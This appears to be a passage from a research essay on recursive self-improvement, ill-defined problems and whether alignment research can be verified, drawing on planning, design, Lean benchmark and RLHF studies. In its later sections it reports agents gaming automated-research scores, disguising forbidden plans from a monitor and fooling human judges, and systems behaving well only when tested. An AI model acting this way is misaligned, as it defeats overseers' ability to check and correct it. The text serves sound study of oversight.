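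Even a real gain may not come from a better improver. Suppose two systems both score zero, but any improver would raise the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.8. If an early improver works on the first and a later one on the second, the later one will look much better. To compare them fairly, researchers must give both improvers identical copies of one system and the same budget, then test what each produces.

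Chen and colleagues looked for this and other kinds of evidence in papers posted up to 17 October 2026 whose title or abstract mentions recursive self-improvement or a close variant. They found 90 experimental studies that describe their own systems in these terms.

| What the study reports | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| A test beyond the tasks that guided development, counting partial or unclear separation | 81 of 90 |
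| A test on tasks that played no part in selecting changes | 54 of 90 |
| At least two runs of the whole loop, each with a separate test of the result | 20 of 90 |
| Earlier and later improvers compared from the same start with the same budget | 4 of the 26 that claim a better improver |

In MetaRSI, one of the four, the updated improver raised the score of one copy of a system by 7.2 points, while the original improver raised that of an identical copy by 4.9. Another, STOP, found that its updated improver helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on two weaker models. The Red Queen study isn't among the four because it compared changing evaluators with fixed ones. That tests whether changing the evaluator helps, not whether the system became a better improver.

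Chen and colleagues also examined *Hyperagents*, in a separate set of well-known works. They didn't count its transfer test because the test moved the task agent together with the meta agent. The result for the meta agent alone appears in a version dated 3 November 2026, after their cut-off. It seems to meet their standard if 50 rounds count as equal budgets.

In 14 of the 90 studies, the system changes its own evaluator, marking scheme or tests. Eight of these 14 report no fixed outside reference for the changes.

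The language model that did the audit's first round of classification made errors. A person independently classified a random sample of 30 studies, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements without knowing which answers came from whom, siding with the person 174 times. Among the sampled studies that call their systems self-improving, 45% had tested on tasks not used for selection, compared with 60% in the full count. The published totals therefore probably make the evidence look somewhat better than it is.

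### Rates of improvement

*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) measures how efficiently an agent turns experience into better performance. The language model's weights stay fixed, but after each round of games the model studies what happened and may revise a collection of tools, strategies and notes for later games. In chess, it learns from 16 games per round, then plays 12 new games at the same level and 12 against stronger opponents. It never sees the results of these test games.

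Plasticity is the gain in test score divided by the cost of learning, which includes playing the training games and revising the tools. Singh and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the scores and measure both gain and cost at the point where the curve has completed 90% of its rise. An agent that has gained 27 points and spent $100 by then has a plasticity of 270 points per $1,000.

Averaged over chess, Go and Hex, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest plasticity, at 298, while Claude Fable 5 had only 57 but reached the highest score. The ranking didn't hold for every task. In NetHack, a long dungeon game, GPT-5.6 Sol got worse over 40 rounds, with its average score falling from about 570 points to about 420. Plasticity also depends on what companies charge, so halving a model's price would double its plasticity even if it learned no differently.

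The protocol tests for lasting gains on new games, but it doesn't separate the value of experience from that of extra computation. It also measures how well an agent improves, but not whether the agent gets better at improving. Testing that would require comparing the agent's early and late revisions from the same starting collection.

AI companies can watch for such an effect in their own research. In an index published in September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the ratings may share the models' biases. In its system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, the company said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration.

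The two findings are compatible. If Claude took over tasks that used to fill 26% of the time and finished them instantly, while everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. So an index of who leads the work can rise a long way before the pace of research doubles.

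## Problems whose requirements emerge during the work

The Red Queen Gödel Machine can replace its reviewers because it checks each candidate against a fixed set of conference decisions. People who plan a city or design a new product often have no such fixed standard. They start with an ill-defined problem, meaning that nobody can yet write a complete test for a solution, and they learn what a good solution must do by working on it. Such problems are the best argument that stating a problem requires knowing its solution.

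### Wicked problems

Rittel and Webber (1973) made this argument about public policy in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, at a time when Americans were protesting against highways and renewal schemes that professionals had planned. They called a problem "tame" if it is clear what the task is and whether someone has solved it, as with an equation or a chess puzzle that asks for checkmate in five moves. They called policy problems "wicked", meaning tricky rather than evil, because neither of these things is clear.

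Someone who sets a tame problem can write down everything a competent solver needs to know. Rittel and Webber argued that this is impossible for a wicked problem, because what the solver needs to know depends on their ideas for solving it. In their example, a planner who takes poverty to mean low income has to ask what causes low income. If the cause is a weak regional economy, the planner needs to study the economy. If it is a lack of skills, the problem extends to the schools, and the planner has to find out where they go wrong. If it is bad health, the planner needs to look at health services. Each diagnosis also implies a remedy, since anyone who blames poor mental health services is already proposing to improve them. To list all the relevant information in advance, the planner would have to know every conceivable solution, so Rittel and Webber concluded that "the problem can't be defined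 until the solution has been found".

For the same reason, they said, wicked problems have no stopping rule. A chess player is finished at checkmate, but a planner could always trace the causes of poverty further or look for a better plan, and stops because time, money or patience has run out. The results don't settle whether the problem is solved, either. A new freeway, for example, has consequences for decades, and the groups it affects judge them by different values.

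The argument moves too quickly from the direction of a remedy to the remedy itself. If the diagnosis is poor schools, "improve the schools" follows, but a planner who says it may not know how to improve a school. A planner can also state a test before choosing a diagnosis, for example that no family's income should fall below a certain level.

Rittel and Webber's better point is that such a test leaves out a lot. They observe that a city could lower its crime figures by repealing the laws against car theft, but car owners would be no better off. They thought constructing the measure of performance was the wicked part of a planning problem, and very likely more essential than finding the plan that scores best on it.

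### Designing a house

*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) appeared in the same year as Rittel and Webber's paper and amounts to a reply, though it doesn't mention them. Simon thought computers wouldn't need a new kind of method for ill-structured problems. His main example is an architect who designs a new house instead of using a standard plan.

In Simon's example, a client gives an architect the size of the family and a budget. At this stage the architect has no definite test for whether a house design is acceptable, and no list of possible houses, since the architect might consider building with wood, marble or even ice. But the architect can divide the task into a floor plan and a structure, then divide the structure into supports, roof, outer covering and utilities, and so on down to the heating system.

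When the architect gets to the heating, they remember or look up what it has to do. In Simon's example, it must keep the house at 70°F when the temperature outside is −5°F, a difference of 75 degrees. Suppose the walls have an area of 3,000 square feet, and each square foot loses 0.1 BTU (a unit of heat) per hour for every degree of difference. The walls then lose 0.1 × 3,000 × 75, or 22,500 BTU an hour. If we ignore the roof and windows, the architect now has an ordinary engineering problem with a clear test of whether the heating can supply that much. The architect then turns to another part of the house, which brings its own requirements. Simon called such a problem well structured in the small but ill structured in the large.

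He found the same pattern in an account of how the British navy designed battleships. Senior officers began with general features such as speed and armour. Specialists in guns, engines, torpedoes and signals then added their requirements one after another, until about 14 departments had taken part.

If Simon is right, an architect can start work knowing only what bears on the part at hand, without knowing every possible solution. But he concedes that the architect has no definite test for a design at the start, and that some requirements may never come to mind. A later decision can break a requirement the design had met, without the architect noticing. The result can also depend on the order of the work, so an architect who designs the facade before the rooms will produce a different kind of house. Meeting every requirement that came up therefore doesn't guarantee a good house.

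In the battleship account, the departments usually found late in the process that their requirements conflicted, and they met to agree on the compromises that would "least impair the value of the ship". Each department could test its own part, but somebody still had to judge how much armour was worth giving up for speed.

Most requirements in Simon's account come from memory, handbooks and specialists, so somebody knew them before the work began. He also allows for surprises from the outside world. For example, nobody predicted that New York's air would change the colour of the Seagram Building.

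### Specifications for software

Programmers often try to agree on a specification with their customer before writing any code. In *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, Swartout and Balzer (1982) argued that the two activities can't be kept apart, for two reasons. First, the available technology may force a change in the specification. Suppose the specification calls for a stack, a list in which a program adds and removes items only at the top. If the programmers store the stack in an array, a block of memory that typically has a fixed size, they may have to limit the stack's length. Second, programmers may see ways to improve the specification while implementing it. For example, if they need a search command for a text editor, they may use an existing routine that also handles wild cards, symbols that stand for any text, and then decide to add wild cards to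 the specification.

The stack is the weaker example, because the original specification still describes what the customer wanted, and the customer only has to decide whether the limit matters. With the search command, the customer ends up wanting something new, which can make the old test wrong. If an asterisk now stands for any text, a search for an asterisk no longer finds only asterisks, so a program that meets the new specification fails the old one.

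William Swartout and Robert Balzer belonged to a research group that had designed Gist, a formal language for specifying what a program should do without saying how. Feather (1984) reported in *Specification and Transformation* that even in this group, attempts to implement a specification sometimes led people to change it. But they could find some mistakes without trying to implement the specification. Swartout built a tool that translated Gist specifications into English, and even experienced users found that it helped them locate errors.

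*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI coding agents recover requirements that a client has left out. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and can question a simulated client, a language model that has the full requirements. It must then write the software without further help. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed every test on 67 tasks. It scored 87.5% on separate questions about what the client wanted, so misunderstanding the client may not explain all its failures. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because one failed test is enough to fail a task.

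This simulated client has all the requirements from the start and never changes them, so the agents only have to recover requirements that already exist. Li and colleagues compiled the full requirements afterwards, by having GPT-6 Astra analyse recorded conversations between real clients and freelancers. In conversations where requirements came up after the initial request, an average of 69% of those later requirements appeared in the first quarter of the recorded period. The clients may have known the ones that appeared after that all along, or thought of them only after seeing some of the work.

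### Formal statements that miss the theorem

Mathematics might seem safe from this trouble, at least when a computer checks the proofs. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if it establishes the formal statement it is attached to. But Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, point out that the kernel can't check whether this statement matches the problem somebody had in mind. They ran automatic checks on about 10,000 formal problems from five benchmarks and their variants. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, about 400 of which came with proof of a defect, such as a counterexample. (Many of the problems are versions of each other, so these counts aren't error rates.)

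One faulty statement concerned the smallest period N of a repeating sequence. Its formal version required that no number smaller than N be a period. But under the definition used, 0 is a period of every sequence, because shifting a sequence by no places leaves it unchanged. No sequence could meet the requirement, so a prover could derive any conclusion from it.

In another case, the original problem was already wrong. It claimed that the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy satisfy

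x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x.

The solution x = 0, y = 1 gives u = 1, so the left side is √3, or about 1.73. But the powers of 2 + √3 start at 1 and 3.73, so none equals 1.73. The correct formula has u + x√3 on the left, which in this case gives 1, the first of those powers.

Checking one small case is enough to expose this error, without a proof of the correct theorem. Sometimes an attempt at a proof gives the first sign of an error. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three false statements that had survived several rounds of an AI agent's own checks. The agent kept failing to finish the proofs and proposed increasingly drastic rewrites, until a person found counterexamples. The paper recommends that people treat repeated failure as a reason to re-examine the statement.

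An error that makes a theorem too easy produces no such warning, because the proof succeeds. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found both kinds of error in a widely used benchmark. Sixteen problems were impossible to prove as written, and others were so simplified that a model could earn full credit without solving the original problem.

### Nine designers and a litter bin

Dorst and Cross (2001), in *Creativity in the design process*, studied how designers handle an incomplete assignment. They gave nine industrial designers, each with at least five years' experience, two and a half hours to design a litter disposal system for a new Dutch train. The designers thought aloud in front of two cameras and could ask for information sheets on topics such as materials or passengers' opinions. Five design teachers then scored each concept from 1 to 10 on overall quality and on five aspects, including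 creativity and ergonomics.

All nine designers interpreted the assignment differently, and they kept redefining it as they worked. One decided after 20 minutes that the assignment covered getting litter off the train as well as collecting it. He later went back to the existing method of emptying the bins, and dropped an idea for combining the bin with a seat because he was short of time.

The designers also had an idea in common. The information sheets mentioned in various places that newspapers made up 40% of the litter, that passengers left them on luggage racks, that cleaners complained about collecting them and that the railway was thinking about recycling. All nine put most of this together and decided to collect newspapers separately, and all nine thought the idea was original. (So had 21 students in an earlier study.)

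Dorst and Cross describe this as co-evolution, a model they took from Mary Lou Maher and colleagues. A designer finds some structure in the problem, which suggests part of a solution. That part changes how the designer sees the problem, and the process continues until problem and solution fit together. But the newspaper idea is rather weak evidence that attempts reveal requirements, because the relevant facts were on the sheets before anyone drew anything. The study was also small and used a single laboratory assignment. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* supports the model's wider relevance by finding regular episodes of co-evolution in the work of design teams. However, *The Evolution of “Co-evolution” (Part I)* notes that researchers use the term for a range of distinct concepts.

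### Three claims about tests

The litter assignment can help separate three claims about how tests depend on solutions. The most extreme, that nobody can state any test without already having a solution, is false. A railway can require that no litter remain in the carriages at the end of the day, and that cleaners spend no more than a minute on each bin, without a design in mind. The five judges didn't need a model answer either, and their overall scores were fairly consistent, with a reliability of 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even if Rittel and Webber's argument succeeds, it concerns everything a solver might need to know, and a test can require much less.

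A more plausible claim is that nobody can state a complete test before making some attempts. After 26 minutes, one designer thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor of the train. This would pass both of the railway's tests, since the carriage stays clean and there are no bins to empty. Most people would reject the idea at once and add a rule that nothing may fall on the track, but they might not think of this rule until somebody suggests a hole.

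They could have thought of it beforehand, however. The designer learned that the train's toilets already emptied onto the rails, and anyone who knew and disliked this could have written the rule. The claim is about what people are likely to foresee, which depends on how familiar the task is. An architect who reuses a standard plan can also reuse its list of requirements, and Euler's conjecture came with a complete test. For a new kind of product or policy, the claim is probably true. The Lean errors support it, since people left out conditions even when they were trying to be exact. But the claim doesn't imply that specifying a problem requires already having a solution, because the hole was a bad solution, and its faults helped to complete the test.

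The last claim, that the right test changes with the solution, is true of many detailed requirements. The same designer went on to a container that sucks in litter and compresses it, which would need tests for noise and blockages. A newspaper rack needs neither test, but it has to hold the papers from a full train. Both sets of tests serve aims that the two designs share, such as a clean and comfortable train. Similarly, if the architect of Simon's house chooses walls that lose heat twice as fast, the heating has to supply 45,000 BTU an hour instead of 22,500, but the aim is still to keep the house at 70°F.

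Sometimes the aim changes too. The designer found the toilets so primitive that he decided to improve them as well. A system that also dealt with toilet waste would then deserve credit that it wouldn't have earned under the original assignment. But he couldn't decide this alone, and he asked to consult the railway about his interpretation of the task. Comparing the suction container with the rack requires a standard that applies to both, because every design would succeed if each could be judged by its own aims.

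Rittel and Webber would answer that public policy has no such standard, because different groups want different things and nobody has the authority to say which group is right. This is a serious objection, but it doesn't show that stating a problem requires knowing its solution. Passengers, cleaners and taxpayers could know every possible design and its consequences and still disagree about which one to build.

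## Whether alignment can be judged before it is solved

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people would want. As with public policy, people want different things. But even if everyone agreed, nobody could write down a complete test for alignment.

Partial tests of alignment are easy to write. A developer can require a model to refuse to help build a bomb, or to admit when it doesn't know an answer. A complete test would have to cover every situation the system might meet, including some that nobody can safely stage. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that developers can't put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm to see what it does. They have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results imply. A system could pass any test of behaviour by behaving well only when it thought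 someone was testing it. To catch it, developers might have to understand how training shapes a system's goals, which is much of what alignment researchers are trying to find out.

So a complete test may well require much of the solution. But people might recognise good behaviour that they cannot define, or good alignment research that they could not do themselves.

### Learning a goal from comparisons

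Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that recognition can be enough to train a system. One of their aims was to get a simulated robot called Hopper to do backflips. The training had four parts, which ran at the same time:

1. The robot moved about, at first at random, and the program picked out pairs of video clips one to two seconds long.
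2. A person chose the clip that looked closer to a backflip, or marked the two as equal or impossible to compare.
3. A reward model learned to predict these choices by giving each moment of a clip a reward.
4. Reinforcement learning trained the robot to earn more of the predicted reward, which produced new clips to compare.

If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model gives to two clips, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

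e^(R₁)/(e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)).

Equal totals give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. If the person picks the clip with the lower total, training shifts the rewards towards that choice. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that one careless choice wouldn't distort the rewards too much.

After about 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright each time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which worked, though the result was less elegant. Recognizing good backflips therefore saved effort, but it wasn't the only way to specify the goal.

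Minsky's comparator could only pick the better of two attempts, whereas a reward model also scores attempts that nobody has compared. A reward model can even be a better progress signal than the true reward. On eight simulated robot tasks with known rewards, Christiano and colleagues used a program that compared attempts by their true reward. With 1,400 comparisons, the robots did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also gave credit for whatever usually comes before success. People can give such credit too. In the racing game *Enduro*, an agent that explores at random has trouble passing other cars, but human judges tended to prefer clips in which it came closer to passing.

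The method works only as far as the judges can recognise success. On the video game *Qbert*, agents trained on human choices never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. OpenAI describes another experiment in which a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The team added lines to the picture to help judges estimate depth, but could do so only after someone had noticed the problem.

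Judges also have to keep watching as the behaviour changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons for *Pong* at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and its rallies never ended.

Developers have since applied the same idea to language models, with people comparing written answers. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, reports in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that OpenAI's InstructGPT needed about 50,000 comparisons. For Meta's Llama 2-Chat, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives a figure of more than 1.4 million. Preferences remain a common training signal, often without a separate reward model. When Chen and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to make a model less power-seeking, 95% of the methods the agents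 proposed used preferences. Language models now do some of the judging too, but the Red Queen experiments show that they can be too lenient towards AI-written work.

### Is research easier to check than to do?

Most people can recognise a backflip in a second or two. It is harder to judge a proposal for keeping an AI system honest when the system is more capable than its makers. Leike argued in 2022 that people don't have to solve alignment themselves, because they can build an AI system to do the research and then check its work. He thinks checking the research is easier than doing it.

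He finds the same pattern in many fields. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. He also gives exceptions, such as nutritional supplements. Buyers can't check the contents without laboratory equipment, and many products don't contain what is listed on their labels.

For research, Leike's evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, whose organisers had two committees review the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite the same kind of experiment as evidence that peer review is a weak test, because a second committee would reject about half of the accepted papers.

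Both descriptions can be true. Suppose two committees each accept 250 of 1,000 papers and disagree about 230. The second committee then rejects 115 of the first's 250 choices, or 46%, but the two agree about the other 770 papers, or 77% of the total. If they chose at random, they would agree about 62.5% of the time, so the reviewers detect something, but not a great deal. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, since both committees may miss the same flaw.

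John Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) challenges the principle that checking a solution is easier than producing one. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P versus NP, which people often cite in support of the principle, does not show that it holds in general. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. It is easy to write one that prints "hello" and stops, but Turing proved that no procedure can determine for every program whether it stops.

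In the comments, one reader answered that a customer who asks for such a program and gets a baffling one can send it back and ask for a clearer one. Someone defending Wentworth replied that this doesn't help much if the supplier is looking for programs that fool the customer. The customer then has to rule out every possible flaw, while the supplier needs only one that the customer doesn't think of. Leike himself gives an example in which someone plants a hidden fault in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will miss the fault in the training code.

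A comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment* argues that selecting research proposals that look good to reviewers also selects proposals that mislead them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, also doubts that people can tell good proposals from merely persuasive ones.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals are sound, and reviewers accept nine of the sound proposals and 5% of the unsound ones. They accept about 58 proposals, of which 15% are sound. Now suppose an AI system learns to exploit the reviewers' mistakes, so that they accept half of the unsound proposals even though they are no more careless than before. Fewer than 2% of the accepted proposals are then sound.

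Leike replies that if people couldn't recognise good alignment research, human researchers would be in trouble too, because anyone who found a solution couldn't convince the others. This is a good reason to think that people can recognise some good research, but it doesn't show that they could judge research produced by a system trained to win their approval. Bowkis and colleagues expect such training to leave mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

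### Helping the judge

AI can help a human judge. Leike reports that a language model trained to criticise answers helped people find 50% more flaws than they found without it. In his plan, recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people evaluate a task, and those evaluations become the training signal for a more capable system. That system can then help people evaluate harder tasks.

In a related proposal called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, and each tries to expose the flaws in the other's case. The judge only has to recognise a flaw once a debater has pointed it out. One commenter on Wentworth's post observed that this is usually easy in computer security. A weakness in a program may be very hard to spot, but someone who has found one can prove it by breaking in.

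Another reader objected that it is much harder to confirm that a program has no weaknesses. Similarly, almost two centuries without a counterexample hadn't proved Euler's conjecture, and a single one then refuted it. An assistant that keeps finding flaws in a proposal is useful, but when it stops finding them, people still don't know whether any remain.

Debate also has trouble with claims that are hard to refute. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime. An honest debater could refute this by giving two factors for the judge to multiply. But finding the factors may be infeasible, even if the honest debater has run a quick statistical test showing that the number isn't prime.

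Leike answers that the honest system can explain the statistical test to the judge. If a system relies on an intuition that it can't explain, its assistant can point out the missing evidence and people can discard the work, though they would lose some correct results. Leike accepts that this loss could be substantial, but he thinks alignment research could tolerate it better than a commercial product could.

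Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe a problem that remains even if every result is correct. To decide whether a system is safe, people have to combine many results, and they need to know how much those results depend on each other. Suppose each of three tests has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous system. If the tests are independent, all three will miss it one time in 1,000. But if half of each test's misses come from the same false assumption, all three will miss it at least 5% of the time, or 50 times as often.

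Nobody has correct answers against which to check estimates of how much a set of experiments has in common. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to be harder to estimate when AI agents do the research, because copies of a model share the same weights and training data. They doubt that debate or recursive reward modelling, in their current forms, can solve this problem. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose mistaken estimates, but in alignment people might discover the mistake only after releasing a dangerous system.

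### Ten failures with benchmarks

*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* observes that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others. Chen and colleagues chose an easier part, where public benchmarks already measure the behaviour researchers want to change. Their automated researchers, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten failures in small language models.

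| Failure | Behaviour that the benchmarks look for |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's belief instead of sticking to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | Obeying an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful steps to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | Stating, under pressure, what the model privately knows to be false |
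| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group affect what the model writes |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without signalling what it doesn't know |

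For each failure, the agents worked on three to five benchmarks. Some score answers by a fixed rule, some use a language model to grade them, and others grade a record of the model's behaviour over several turns. The jailbreak benchmarks use three tricks: adding a string of text that confuses the model, asking it to play a role, and rewording the request.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

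(new score − old score)/(1 − old score).

A method that raises a model from 60% to 80% therefore scores 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

The agents never saw the test questions. They had up to 48 hours to repeatedly train models, for about 30 minutes each, and submit them for scoring. On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that was undisclosed to the agents. The chosen methods mostly still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and in Petri, an automated audit that uses a language model to provoke bad behaviour over several turns. Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered, because methods developed on a single one didn't generalise.

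These improvements were partial. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system achieved 23% and 29% of the possible improvement. On the seven failures for which experienced researchers had contributed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after about six hours on average. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of that lead is probably luck.

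A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer.

Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, train an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 against a Petri audit of all ten failures. With only about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But the audit was now the objective, so the 65% doesn't show how the model would do on a test that Sonnet 5 hadn't optimised for.

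People chose the ten failures and the benchmarks, and the agents had no score to optimise for a failure that nobody had yet thought to measure. Finding out what else to measure may be the harder part of alignment research. The study also did not test whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning, or whether they extend to failures that appear only after a system has worked on its own for days.

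### Two research questions without benchmarks

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents open questions instead of scores. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked the original authors to grade the agents' papers. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tabular data can handle. The main agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, as in Chen and colleagues' main experiments, and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question.

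They did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven colleagues who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck on errors. Their first hypotheses also resembled those of the original authors.

But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Its reviewer called that conclusion "a huge leap".

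This evidence comes from only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures. The two studies differ in many ways, but the agents in the first probably succeeded partly because they got a numerical score after every attempt.

In the second study, a separate copy of the model reviewed the agents' drafts about fifteen times and never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but it listed the most serious ones alongside minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to redesign the experiments. They therefore had a test that correctly rejected their drafts, but not much of a progress signal.

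This fits Leike's view that evaluating research is easier than producing it, since the same model could criticise a paper it couldn't fix. But as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Researchers could test whether the AI reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones by also giving it the original papers and some persuasive papers that contain a hidden flaw.
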